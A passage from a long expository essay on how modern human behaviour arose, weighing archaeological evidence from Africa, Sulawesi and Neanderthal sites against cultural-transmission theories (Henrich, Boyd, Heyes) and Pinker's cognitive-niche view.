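Small blades and flakes are harder to interpret. A microlith, a tiny shaped piece of stone, is too small to use in the hand, so its maker must have fixed it to a handle or shaft. The maker had to prepare the shaft, the cutting edge and some glue or binding separately, with the finished tool in mind. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4-3 Southern Dispersal* (Shipton 2026) reports that people at Panga ya Saidi, a cave on the Kenyan coast, switched about 68 ka from moderate-sized limestone tools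 to very small flakes of quartz and chert, a flint-like stone. But toolmakers have repeatedly invented microliths with one blunted edge, so similar pieces in two regions need not have a common origin.

These finds are strong evidence that people made ornaments, engravings and bone tools before 50 ka, but weaker evidence about what kind of mind this required. Some researchers think making a symbol requires a sophisticated understanding of other people's thoughts, because the maker must intend viewers to recognise that the maker is trying to communicate. Sterelny and Hiscock reply that many symbols do not require this. If everyone in one group paints the same ochre pattern on their shields, an observer can learn by simple association that the pattern goes with the group. So even a securely dated bead does not prove that its wearer had full language.

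### Longa's objection

Longa accepts this evidence and that modern behaviour arose gradually in Africa. But he objects that McBrearty and Brooks misdescribed their opponents, since hardly anyone who believed in a human revolution thought it had started in Europe.

Longa goes through four of the people McBrearty and Brooks cited. Klein wrote in 2000 that the advance had happened in Africa, and in 2002 he and Blake Edgar called the European Upper Paleolithic an outgrowth of a change there perhaps 5,000 years earlier. Ofer Bar-Yosef looked for the source in East Africa or the Levant, the lands along the eastern Mediterranean. Paul Mellars had discussed early signs of modern technology in southern Africa in 1989, eleven years before McBrearty and Brooks. Jared Diamond, who popularised the phrase "great leap forward", also placed its origin outside Europe and even said the innovations had appeared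 at different times. Longa agrees with the archaeologist Steven Mithen, who said McBrearty and Brooks had set up a straw man.

The objection is fair but incomplete. Longa allows that there may be another kind of Eurocentrism, in which researchers see an abrupt change in Europe and assume that the change in Africa was abrupt too. Klein and Bar-Yosef might have made this mistake. It is the more important one, because both sides already place the change in Africa and disagree only about how fast it happened.

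### Why a steady climb does not fit either

If people had gradually assembled a package, later groups should have kept most of what earlier groups could make and added to it. Scerri and Will checked each region for this pattern and found no continent-wide build-up. Many innovations took hold in one region and later disappeared.

Three traditions in southern Africa illustrate the problem. At Varsche River, people made eggshell flasks and heated stone so that they could work it into small pieces. After about 80 ka, their toolkit again became much like those of their neighbours. Still Bay people (about 75 to 70 ka) made seashell beads, used red pigment, carved bone and finished fine stone spearheads by pressing off tiny flakes. The somewhat later Howiesons Poort tradition had beads of ostrich eggshell instead of seashell, and small standardised stone tips, probably for arrows, instead of the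 spearheads. Its makers seem to have had a different toolkit rather than an expanded version of the Still Bay one.

The Middle Stone Age did not begin everywhere at once either. Blackwood, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Regional variability in the Acheulian to Middle Stone Age transition*, report that toolmakers in the interior of South Africa had stopped making handaxes by about 291 to 279 ka. At Amanzi Springs, near the south coast, the team found Middle Stone Age tools from about 230 ka in layers above those containing handaxes. In some other regions, people kept making handaxes long after that.

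The Middle Stone Age ended just as unevenly. By 32,000 years ago, people at Shum Laka in Cameroon were making small quartz flakes of the later kind, about 25,000 years after people at Mumba in East Africa. Elsewhere in West Africa, Middle Stone Age toolmaking lasted into the present warm period, which began less than 12,000 years ago. Nobody thinks that these West Africans had less capable brains than their contemporaries who were taking up farming in the Near East, so in this case at least, old-fashioned tools are not evidence of lesser ability.

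Shea tried to measure variety directly. He took East African sites from between 284,000 and 6,000 years ago and recorded which of five basic methods of flaking stone their inhabitants had used:

1. striking flakes from a pebble as the need arises
2. shaping a large tool, such as a handaxe, on both faces
3. preparing a block of stone so that a flake of a planned shape comes off, known as the prepared-core method
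4. striking long parallel-sided blades from a block, one after another
5. making microliths

Shea found that people in all periods used a varied mix of methods, with neither a steady accumulation nor a sudden jump. This is useful evidence because East Africa has the longest continuous record of our species, and stone survives almost anywhere. But Shea calls the five-part scheme crude. It records whether people used a method, however rarely or badly, and leaves out everything they made of wood, skin or fibre.

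Over 300,000 years the general trend was towards more techniques and more variety, although over any 10,000 years in any one region it might have been up, down or level. Prepared cores, handles and stone brought from a distance spread widely across Africa early in the Middle Stone Age and stayed in use. Sterelny and Hiscock accept that people innovated faster after about 100 ka and that regions became more distinct. The switch to small tools at Panga ya Saidi lasted through all 15 later occupation layers, although people changed their methods of flaking several times.

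Scerri and Will conclude that people had much the same mental abilities throughout but expressed them differently, and they give a large role to population size and contact between populations. They describe a weakening link between modern bodies and modern behaviour from about 300 ka. This goes beyond McBrearty and Brooks, who tied the beginning of modern behaviour to a new kind of human.

### How secure the dates are

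Every version of this argument depends on dates. In *Revolution, modernity, and the dispersal of Homo sapiens beyond Africa*, Groucutt (2026) argues that these dates are less certain than they look. He says the fossil, genetic and archaeological evidence for the spread of our species fits together uneasily. He blames this partly on dating problems and biased samples, and partly on the continuing influence of the concepts of "revolution" and "modernity", which he considers outdated for describing both anatomy and behaviour.

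Radiocarbon dating is least reliable around the time of the supposed revolution. Half the radioactive carbon in a bone decays every 5,730 years, so only about 0.24 per cent remains after 50,000 years. A little modern carbon from roots or groundwater can then make the bone seem much younger. A bone with no radioactive carbon left will date to about 37,000 years if 1 per cent of its carbon is modern contamination. Poorly cleaned samples from very different periods can therefore all seem to be about 40,000 years old. Chemists now remove contamination much better than they did when the idea of a human revolution took hold, but the dates of some sites remain uncertain. At Boker Tachtit in Israel, radiocarbon dates an early Upper Paleolithic industry to about 50,000 years ago, while another method gives dates of up to 57,000 years ago for the same layers.

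The other method, luminescence dating, measures how long ago buried mineral grains were last exposed to sunlight. It reaches back hundreds of thousands of years, but with wide margins of error. The first Middle Stone Age tools at Amanzi Springs are dated to 230,000 years ago, give or take 18,000 years, while the Still Bay tradition lasted about 5,000 years in total. An equally short episode could have occurred in the early Middle Stone Age without anyone being able to tell whether it came before or after a similar one elsewhere. Amanzi Springs also has a gap in its record, because erosion cut into the deposits between the last handaxe layer (about 311 ka) and the first layer without handaxes. People there may have changed their tools at any time in the roughly 80,000 missing years.

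The evidence also depends on where archaeologists have dug. Most African evidence comes from the Rift Valley and from short stretches of coast in the far south and north. Blackwood and colleagues point out that nearly all the sites on South Africa's southern coastal plain, famous for early beads and engravings, are caves and rock shelters with deposits younger than about 125,000 years. The apparent increase in symbolic objects after that date may partly reflect an increase in places where such objects could survive.

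These problems weaken both the claim that many things changed together at 50 ka and, at least for the oldest innovations, the claim that innovations appeared at different times in different regions. The Still Bay and Howiesons Poort are recent enough, and archaeologists have dated them often enough, that their appearance and disappearance are fairly well established.

### When a break is an arrival

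A sudden change at one site can mean that the inhabitants learned or invented something, or that other people moved in. It can be hard to tell which, as at one cave and rock shelter on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. *A near-continuous archaeological record of Pleistocene human occupation at Leang Bulu Bettue* (Burhan, Hakim and colleagues, 2025) describes seven seasons of digging there, down to about 8 metres. In the deep layers, somewhere between 208 and 132 ka, the occupants butchered animals and struck simple flakes from cobbles. They mostly ate anoas, which are dwarf buffalo, and sometimes relatives of the elephant.

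By about 40 ka this way of life had disappeared. The people in the upper layers made smaller tools of chert, ground pigments, wore ornaments of animal bone and teeth, and made small works of art. An archaeologist who assumed one population had lived there throughout would see a revolution at 40 ka as sharp as the European one.

Burhan and colleagues suggest instead that *Homo sapiens* may have replaced an older kind of human. Hominins had been on Sulawesi for at least 1.04 million years, long before our species existed. The upper layers contained part of a *Homo sapiens* jaw, and a nearby cave has a painting at least 51,200 years old of human-like figures with a wild pig. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has found a fossil of the people who made the cobble tools. The painting is also some 11,000 years older than the latest possible date for the change at Leang Bulu Bettue. Two populations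 may have shared the island for a long time, or the newcomers may have been slow to use this cave.

The neighbouring island of Flores has fossils of both. At the cave of Liang Bua, the preferred stone changed between 50 and 47 ka, when the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* gave way to *Homo sapiens*. The evidence for an arrival is much better here.

But an arrival explains only the local break, not why these people spread when others did not. A supporter of Klein would say that their brains had changed before they set out. Shipton also thinks they had an advantage, but he attributes it to their tools. He traces very small stone flakes from Kenya at 68 ka to Yemen at 55 ka, India at about 48 ka and Australia soon after. He suggests that bows and compound tools helped their makers replace both other hominins and earlier migrants of our own species. The replacement of those earlier migrants would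 be hard to explain with a theory based on the origin of the species, since they were *Homo sapiens* too.

Another possibility is that the newcomers had no advantage. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* attributes the Neanderthals' disappearance to repeated migration and chance. If *Homo sapiens* had succeeded through better culture, it argues, there should be a trail of similar tools from Africa through the Levant to Europe, and archaeologists have found no clear one. Shipton's small flakes might be such a trail for southern Asia, but this is still a proposal based on a few sites in each region, and he admits that excavators have measured and collected small flakes inconsistently.

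### Neanderthals

If ornaments and planning came from a change that only *Homo sapiens* underwent, Neanderthals should not have had them. Archaeologists long regarded regular, seasonally timed shellfish gathering as unique to our species. *Neanderthals gathered shellfish using the same strategies as modern humans, study finds* (2026) reports evidence of it from Los Aviones, a Neanderthal cave on the Spanish coast. The same cave contained perforated and pigment-stained shells that other researchers have dated to about 115 ka, long before *Homo sapiens* is known to have reached Spain. Neanderthals at the Grotte du Renne, the site that puzzled Klein, might have copied their new neighbours, but that explanation does not work for Los Aviones.

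*Long-term cultural continuity across the Neanderthal–modern human sequence at Üçağızlı II Cave* (Baykara, Turan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a site on Turkey's Mediterranean coast where Neanderthals lived from 77,000 to 59,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* from 59,000 to 47,000 years ago. The only human remains are teeth and part of a jaw, and the team told the species apart by the internal structure of the teeth.

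The rest of what the two species left behind is very similar. Live Science's *Neanderthals and modern humans may have shared culture 59,000 years ago* reports that both used flint from the same local sources, flaked it in the same Middle Paleolithic ways, and hunted wild goat, wild boar and two kinds of deer. Both also brought home shells of the sea snail *Columbella rustica*, which was hardly worth eating, although many other shells were available. One shell from the Neanderthal period had changed colour, apparently because someone heated it deliberately. Without the teeth, an archaeologist could easily have attributed the whole sequence to one population.

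The tools in Sulawesi changed, probably because different people had moved in, but at Üçağızlı II the tools stayed the same even though the population changed. Tools alone are therefore a poor guide to who lived at a site, and so to what those people could do.

The evidence about symbols is thinner than the evidence about hunting. The excavators recovered 19,252 stone tools and 24,236 animal bones but only 29 *Columbella* shells, six of them with holes, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. That is about one shell for every thousand years of occupation. Surf and predatory snails also make holes in shells, and nobody knows what, if anything, the shells meant to the people who collected them. Baykara told reporters that the team cannot yet prove direct contact between the two groups, according to Smithsonian magazine. The groups may have learned from each other, or each may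 have picked up attractive shells from the same beach.

The matching tools and prey also do not count against Klein's view. He had argued that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* behaved alike until about 50 ka, and most of the *Homo sapiens* period at Üçağızlı II is older than that. But he would not have expected either species to collect ornaments that early, so the shells count against his view if they are ornaments.

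Differences between the two species remain. No one has found pictures of animals or people that were clearly made by Neanderthals. Some researchers credit them with simple red marks in Spanish caves, but others dispute this. Sterelny and Hiscock describe the gap between the species as shrinking and mostly a matter of degree. They suggest that Neanderthals may have lived in smaller, less connected groups with less food to spare. The archaeologist April Nowell, who was not part of the Üçağızlı team, is more cautious. She told Live Science that if the two species left such similar remains, archaeologists may not yet have been able to detect the real differences between them.

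### What absence can show

People today sometimes knock a few flakes off a river pebble when they need a cutting edge. Shea points out that the results can be indistinguishable from the tools of *Homo habilis*, a hominin that lived about two million years ago. If a campsite contained only such tools, an archaeologist could not tell which species had made them, so simple tools do not show that their makers lacked the ability to make more complex ones.

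The presence of an artefact is therefore stronger evidence than its absence. One securely dated string of beads proves that somebody could make beads, but one site without beads proves very little. How much many such sites prove depends on how often people who can make beads leave some behind. If they do so at one site in 20, the chance that 20 sites all lack beads is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so finding none would be unremarkable. With 60 sites the chance falls to 5 per cent, and the absence starts to look meaningful.

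That calculation treats the sites as independent, but neighbours copy each other. Suppose instead that the 60 sites belong to three regional traditions with 20 sites each. Each tradition has an even chance of including beads, and traditions with beads leave some at one site in 10. The average is still one site in 20, but the chance of finding no beads at any of them rises to about 18 per cent. When customs are regional, digging more sites in the same region helps much less than digging in a new one. This is one reason the African evidence changed the argument so much, and why the large unexplored parts of Africa still matter.

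Many ornaments also rot. Feathers, skins, body paint and wooden carvings work as well for display as shells, but a community that used only these would seem to have had no symbols.

Rare early finds are also hard to interpret. Prepared cores, handles and small shaped points all have forerunners before the Middle Stone Age, but these are few and scattered. These techniques may have been at the limit of what earlier humans could manage. Sterelny and Hiscock suggest instead that a new technique takes a lot of effort at first, so only a few people master it, children get little chance to practise, and a few unlucky deaths can wipe it out. They accept that the first explanation is possible and argue only that archaeologists cannot rule out the second, so a rare technique is not good evidence of a limited mind.

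The later record gives some reason to prefer their explanation. As far as archaeologists know, nobody built large fish weirs, long fences for driving game, or boats that took hundreds of skilled days to make until the last 12,000 years. By then our species had been painting caves for tens of thousands of years. Almost no one thinks the brain changed again around the time of the first farmers, because people on every inhabited continent can learn to build these things. The long absence of a technology is therefore not enough to show that people lacked the mental ability for it.

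Critics complained that no evidence could contradict Klein's mutation. The same problem arises if a lack of finds never counts as evidence that people lacked an ability, because archaeologists then could not discover a difference in ability even if there had been one. Scerri and Will's claim that people had similar mental capacities throughout the Middle Stone Age is consistent with the African finds, but the finds do not prove it. A bead from 75 ka does not show that people at 300 ka, who had longer braincases and left no known beads, could have made one.

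## The view that transmitted culture did most of the work

Tools and beads are poor evidence of how clever their makers were if the makers learned from other people how to make them. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich built an account of human success on this point in *The cultural niche* (2011). They accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and at reasoning about causes. But they argue that these abilities are not enough for survival in even a single habitat, and that people everywhere depend on cumulative culture, a way of living they call the cultural niche.

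Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. Inuit women made winter clothing from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness, and sewed it with needles that left holes narrower than the thread. There were no trees for fuel, so people burned seal fat in soapstone lamps. They made bows from driftwood, horn and antler, which withstand compression better than stretching, so they lashed sinew along the side that stretches. A clever newcomer might think of one or two of these ideas, but would need most of them before the first winter.

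### How copying builds up skill

For Tomasello's ratchet to work, people have to invent improvements and avoid losing them. Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on avoiding loss. Suppose people add k techniques in each generation and pass on a fraction f of those they already have. The stock of techniques, K, then levels off where gains equal losses:

K = k / (1 − f)

If each generation adds 10 techniques and passes on 90 per cent of its stock, the stock settles at 100. Doubling the rate of invention raises it to 200, but passing on 99 per cent instead of 90 raises it to 1,000. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), on Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), calls transmission "maybe the core human skill" for this reason. This calculation assumes a constant rate of invention, but many new techniques combine old ones, so people with a larger stock probably invent faster.

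The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that copying need not help a population if its only benefit is to save people the trouble of finding things out. Suppose the right behaviour is worth 10 units and finding it takes 4 units of effort, which leaves 6. The first copiers get nearly 10 because they copy people who have just found the answer, so copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be out of date or come from somewhere else. Copying stops spreading when it gives the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, because copiers then also get 6 on average. At that point everyone gets the same 6 units they would have got if nobody had copied.

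Boyd and colleagues use this result to challenge the idea that culture is just an easy way to spread what clever people discover. They argue that copying makes a population better adapted only if it also helps people produce better knowledge. Copying can do this in several ways.

People can copy selectively. A hunter who happens to see clear evidence that a certain colour of ice is unsafe can rely on that evidence, while hunters who have seen nothing useful can copy someone else. An animal that can't copy has to act on its own evidence, even when that evidence is poor.

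Copying also lets people start from a design that others have already improved, whereas without it each person's improvements would be lost when they died. This matters because small improvements are easier to find than large ones. Suppose a bow's performance depends on three measurements, and a bowyer changes them at random. A change a tenth as large as the remaining distance to the best design improves the bow 47.5 per cent of the time, while a change as large as the whole distance improves it 25 per cent of the time. With 20 measurements, the figures are about 41 per cent and 1 per cent. So tinkering with a good bow often improves it, but designing one from scratch hardly ever produces a better one.

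Finally, people can copy whoever does best. Boyd and colleagues imagine a boy who sees that his uncle's bow shoots further than his own. It is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait in the sinew, and the boy copies all three features, although only the plait matters. If he copies the shape of the bow from the best bowyer in his village and the plait from the best hunter in the next village, he may end up with a better bow than anyone had before, without inventing anything. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* points out that if people mainly copied the majority instead, a useful novelty would never spread, because every novelty starts out rare.

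The kayak keel used in West Greenland came partly from luck and copying, but also from a hunter who knew what problem he was trying to solve. Inuit hunters there could not fire guns from their kayaks, because the kayak veered off course while they took aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which failed, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him, made even worse rudders, and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates happened to keep the kayak steady, and over the next 50 years hunters refined them into a proper keel.

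*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* allows for people like Reimer. It argues that many people with fairly weak individual intelligence, working over many generations, can produce better designs than any single genius. On this view people do reason, but each contributes only a little.

Copying the successful can also spread a practice that nobody can explain. Fijian women avoid certain sea creatures while they are pregnant or breastfeeding, which protects them from toxins. They learn these taboos mainly from prestigious women. They share the taboos but give quite different reasons for them. Some told anthropologists that a woman who ate shark would have a baby with shark skin. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that this readiness to copy can also spread useless or harmful practices.

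Boyd, Richerson and Henrich say in *The cultural evolution of technology* that nobody knows how accurately people copy outside the laboratory, or whether a technique usually improves only when people also pass on some understanding of how it works. People seldom learn by copying alone. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes most learning as a mixture of trial and error and help from others.

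### Explorers who starved

In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, on their way back from the north of the continent. The Yandruwandha people lived there, and one of their foods was flour made from the hard spore cases of a fern called nardoo. Burke disliked depending on people he considered inferior and rudely refused their gifts of food, according to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*. When the Yandruwandha moved on, the three men gathered nardoo themselves and made cakes from it.

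Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, which the body needs to use the energy in food. The men wasted away even though they ate their fill. Wills wrote in his diary that "starvation on nardoo is by no means unpleasant" apart from the weakness. He and Burke died, probably of beriberi, which is caused by a lack of vitamin B1. King went to the Yandruwandha for help, and they kept him alive until a rescue party came months later.

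The explorers had copied the cakes but not the whole preparation. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, the Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground the flour with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the enzyme less harmful. The Australian Native Plants Society attributes most of the effect to the large amount of water, which washes away or dilutes the enzyme. Neither account suggests that anyone at Cooper Creek knew about the enzyme. Someone who felt full after every meal had little reason to suspect the food, and chemists did not isolate vitamin B1 until the twentieth century.

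However, Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* says that preparing nardoo neutralised only some of the enzyme, and that the Yandruwandha also ate a very varied diet, which supplied the vitamins they needed. The explorers were living almost entirely on nardoo, so even a perfect recipe might not have saved them unless they had also learned where to find other foods.

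Boyd and colleagues give Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition as another example. Ice trapped Franklin's two ships at King William Island in 1846, and everyone on board eventually died, although they had a large library and food for three years. The island had plenty of game, and the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and returned safely.

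Amundsen makes a good comparison because he was also a European in an unfamiliar place. But his expedition had only seven men, against 129 on Franklin's, and the Netsilik themselves lived in small groups. Even expert hunters might have struggled to feed more than a hundred men in one place. Franklin's crew may also have had lead poisoning from their tinned food. And stories of lost explorers are a selected sample, since expeditions that managed well on their own are less memorable. Still, the crew's two winters of failure among plentiful seals and caribou are hard to explain if a forager needs only a good brain.

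### Bitter manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that South American farmers domesticated thousands of years ago. Its bitter varieties can release dangerous amounts of cyanide. In Henrich's account, which Slate Star Codex quotes, Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

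Cassava root stores a compound called linamarin apart from the enzyme that breaks it down. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* explains that crushing the root ruptures its cells and mixes the two, which starts the release of cyanide. Water and heat can then remove the cyanide. The order of the steps also matters, and a good sequence removes 96 to 99 per cent of the poison.

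It would be hard to work out how to remove the cyanide by testing one step at a time. In one kind of Brazilian flour, the roots began with 160 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram. This fell to 149 after grinding, 68 after pressing, and 5 after roasting. Anyone who measured the pulp straight after grinding would have concluded that grinding was nearly useless, although it prepares the root for pressing and roasting.

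Henrich's argument depends on what a cook can notice. Boiling manioc removes its bitterness and prevents the vomiting and stomach pains of acute poisoning. Suppose a Tukanoan mother tries boiling alone and saves hours each day. The manioc tastes fine and nobody seems ill. Years later her family develops a swollen thyroid or damaged nerves, but she has no reason to blame the new recipe, because the traditional method prevents these illnesses and she has never seen manioc cause them. She would do better to copy her mother than to trust her own experiment.

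Henrich sees Africa as a test of this. The Portuguese brought manioc there from South America in the early seventeenth century without the methods of preparing it. Some African peoples worked out effective methods, but these spread slowly, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem in parts of the continent.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the chemistry. According to *Chronic poisoning by hydrogen cyanide in cassava and its prevention* (2002), the body needs protein to dispose of cyanide, and goitre is common where people who live on cassava get too little iodine. An Amazonian family that eats fish may therefore tolerate a dose that would cripple a poor family elsewhere. In some Congolese villages with konzo, a paralysing disease linked to badly prepared cassava, women knew a full method of preparing it but also used shortcuts. People can skip a step they know when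 they are hurried or hungry.

The case also does not show that the method arose without thought, although *Cognition and Culture's Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* collects statements by readers who took Henrich's example that way. Badly prepared bitter manioc can make people ill within hours, so the earliest farmers had some quick feedback to learn from, even if their descendants, who had a method that worked, did not. They also had a reason to persist, since *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, a study of Tukanoan farming, suggests that people prefer the toxic varieties because they yield more. The case is good evidence that learners can benefit from steps they do not understand, but much weaker evidence about how anyone discovered those steps. The *Cultural evolution* commentary (2021) similarly concludes from research on the bows of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, only that sophisticated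 technology can evolve without *complete* causal understanding.

### The same brain with different knowledge

Unlike the explorers, the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland were in a familiar place, but they still lost important tools. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years afterwards the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, no bows and arrows and no fish spears of the kind other Inuit used. They remembered that such things existed but couldn't make them, and they went without the plentiful char in their streams. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862, the Polar Inuit started using the tools again at once, and their numbers grew.

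This is the best evidence of the three, because the same people in the same place lost a body of knowledge and got it back. Henrich has made a similar argument about the loss of tools in Tasmania. These cases show that people need transmitted knowledge to live as foragers. But because the brain stays the same in all of them, they can't show that the brain matters little, or that a different kind of brain could use the same knowledge.

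The explorers also had a culture of their own. They could talk, read, sew and shoot, and lacked only the knowledge that the place required. A person with no culture at all might do far worse, but nobody knows how much worse, because no healthy person grows up without culture.

This view also has to be tested against apes raised in human culture. People have tried to bring up chimpanzees as children, and Boyd and colleagues themselves write that chimpanzees "cannot be socialized to become humans". The chimpanzees do not do as well as humans because they learn so little of the culture around them. Something about the human brain, or at least about how it develops, has to be different for culture to have this effect.

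Boyd and colleagues do not deny this, but they disagree with others about which difference mattered. They point out that flexible intelligence varies a great deal among animals. Chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and monkeys are far more intelligent than opossums, yet none of them has spread across the world as humans have. Boyd and colleagues see a sharp break between humans and even our closest relatives in learning from others, so they credit the ability to learn culturally rather than general cleverness.

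This is a reasonable inference, but it rests on one species. If human reasoning also crossed a threshold that chimpanzees are well short of, the comparison with monkeys and opossums would look the same. Learning from others also depends on the brain as much as reasoning does. The view that culture did most of the work is therefore a claim about what people use their brains for, and it is compatible with a large change in the brain.

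### How culture and brains changed each other

Gene-culture coevolution could have caused such a change. The standard example is the ability to digest milk in adulthood, which spread after some people began keeping animals for milk and then made dairying more worthwhile. Sterelny (2023) stresses that the cultural change in such cases comes first and happens quickly.

Cooking probably had a far larger effect. Henrich reports that the human stomach has only a third of the surface area expected in a primate of our size, and that the colon has 60 per cent of the expected mass. People can manage with so little gut because they do part of their digestion outside the body, by chopping, soaking and heating food. They inherit a gut that depends on somebody knowing how to make a fire, a skill that has to be learned.

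*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) applies the same reasoning to the brain. It proposes that natural selection enlarged brains because they store and manage information, whether an animal discovers it or learns it from others. A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth more dangerous, so it spreads only if there is enough useful information for it to store. A young animal gains more from a large brain when others have more knowledge to pass on. Larger brains then let the group hold more knowledge, which favours still larger brains.

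Muthukrishna and colleagues turned this argument into a mathematical model and a computer simulation. They distinguish a general hypothesis, which applies to many species, from a cumulative one about the runaway growth that they think happened in humans. Runaway growth needs special conditions, including very faithful copying, so the theory does not wrongly predict that every social animal would evolve a human brain. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, found in simulations that such feedback is plausible if individuals occasionally invent useful behaviours that are hard to learn, and more likely if some of these behaviours benefit the individual and others the group.

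Simulations show only that the process could have happened. The main alternative is the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that brains grew because individuals had to outwit one another in competition for status and mates. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* names this and the cultural explanation as the leading hypotheses that could produce runaway growth, since cleverer rivals also make a larger brain more valuable. Both could be partly right, because someone who can follow what another person is thinking is better able both to deceive and to learn.

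The timing of brain growth is another difficulty. Boyd and colleagues suggest that accumulated culture may explain the growth of the brain over the last 500,000 years. But Gingerich found that brains also grew between 2.0 and 1.5 million years ago, and it is much less certain that hominins had cumulative culture by then. Ordinary social learning, without accumulated improvements, may have been enough to start the process, or something quite different may have started it, such as better food.

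If the hypothesis is right, it makes no sense to choose between culture and the brain as the cause of the jump during the period when brains were growing, because each made the other worthwhile. The hypothesis also blurs the line between learning from others and thinking for oneself. A brain that grew because it could hold more culture may also have become better at reasoning, so culture could have been the reason individual ability improved.

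Choosing between culture and changes in the brain makes more sense for the period since about 10,000 years ago, when human brains stopped getting bigger. Feedback between culture and brain size can explain why people were able to accumulate so much knowledge after that, but not why they did so when they did.

### Whether people learn how to learn

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives culture a still larger role. Culture relies on skills such as imitating movements and working out what others think. In her book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), Heyes argues that children learn these skills from other people, much as they learn to read, whereas most researchers assume the skills are inherited. She calls them gadgets, in contrast to instincts.

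Reading is a culturally transmitted skill. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, which is too recent for reading to be an evolved instinct. Yet skilled readers use specialised areas of the brain, and a specific disorder, dyslexia, affects reading. Specialised brain areas and specific disorders are therefore not enough to show that a skill is innate.

Heyes also has direct evidence about imitation. A child can't see its own face, so to copy a facial expression it has to match how the movement looks on someone else with how it feels to make. In the 1970s psychologists reported that newborn babies could do this, which seemed to show that the ability is innate. A large study published in 2016 found no sign of it in newborns. Children get better at imitation slowly, and they seem to learn the match from mirrors, from moving in time with others, and from adults who imitate them. Similarly, children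 come to understand other people's thoughts sooner when adults talk to them more about thoughts and feelings.

*The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Birch and Heyes, 2020) explains how such skills could have developed without special genes for them. It distinguishes two ways a learned trait can spread. In the slow way, parents with a useful skill have more surviving children and teach it to them. Some dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, may be doing this now. They wear sponges on their beaks to search the sea floor for food, and daughters learn the technique from their mothers. In the fast way, a trait spreads because the people who have it attract more learners, whether or not they have more children.

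On their account, skills at first spread slowly among early hominins. Children learned skills from their parents, and later also learned whom to watch by following their parents' gaze. From about 700,000 years ago, people could hold explicit rules in mind, such as "learn to make handaxes from whoever makes the most symmetrical ones." Once learners could pick out the best expert for each task, small improvements could spread within a lifetime. Eventually the skills of learning spread in the same way. Families moved to healthier, better-fed groups, which tended to be those whose members imitated well, and their children became better imitators by growing up there.

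The main objection is that a skill can depend on experience and still have a genetic basis. Children learn to speak only if they hear or see language, but a kitten raised in the same house never learns it. Evidence that babies need practice to imitate therefore doesn't rule out that natural selection helped make the practice effective. The comparison with reading also has a weakness, because many societies have had no writing, but nobody has found one whose members can't imitate, talk or guess at one another's thoughts. Heyes could answer that people are unlikely to have lost such old and useful skills anywhere, which is possible, but an inherited basis explains the same fact more simply.

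Birch and Heyes accept that natural selection gave humans larger brains, longer childhoods, better working memory and more self-control, and that babies are born with a tendency to attend to faces and voices. These differences would explain why chimpanzees raised by people do not pick up the gadgets. So even this theory starts with an inherited change in the brain, though a general one. Birch and Heyes dispute whether genes also provided equipment made specially for culture. They leave that question open for language, which matters more than the other cases because people pass on so much of what they know by talking.

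## The view that individual reasoning came first

Someone has to discover a technique before anyone can pass it on. In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that humans owe their success to an unusual ability to make discoveries by reasoning about cause and effect. In the 1980s, the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore had introduced the term "cognitive niche" for this way of life.

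### The cognitive niche

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought early humans had no use for abstract intelligence, so natural selection could not have produced it. Pinker replies that foragers rely on it to get food. Plants and animals defend themselves with poisons, shells, stealth and speed, which change only as fast as their genes do. A person can think of a new snare in an afternoon, but rabbits would need many generations to evolve a way to avoid it. Pinker's examples of how foragers use this intelligence in *The cognitive niche* include weapons, traps, driving game in groups and removing the poison from plants.

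Tooby, Pinker and others think animal minds consist of many specialised mechanisms for tasks like finding food or choosing a mate, because broad problems are much harder to solve than narrow ones. They think humans alone also evolved "improvisational intelligence", which lets them solve problems their ancestors never met. On this view, a hunter can picture what a noose would do to a deer's leg, alter the design in his head, build it, and adjust it when it fails, all within one lifetime. This summary of the theory comes from Boyd and colleagues, who reject it.

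Language makes each discovery worth more. In *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2013) describes language as a way for people to share what they know about causes and actions. Unlike giving away meat, explaining how to make a snare leaves a hunter with as much as he had before. Suppose each of the 25 adults in a band discovers one useful thing every five years. After 20 years, each would know four useful things if they never talked to one another, but 100 if everyone shared.

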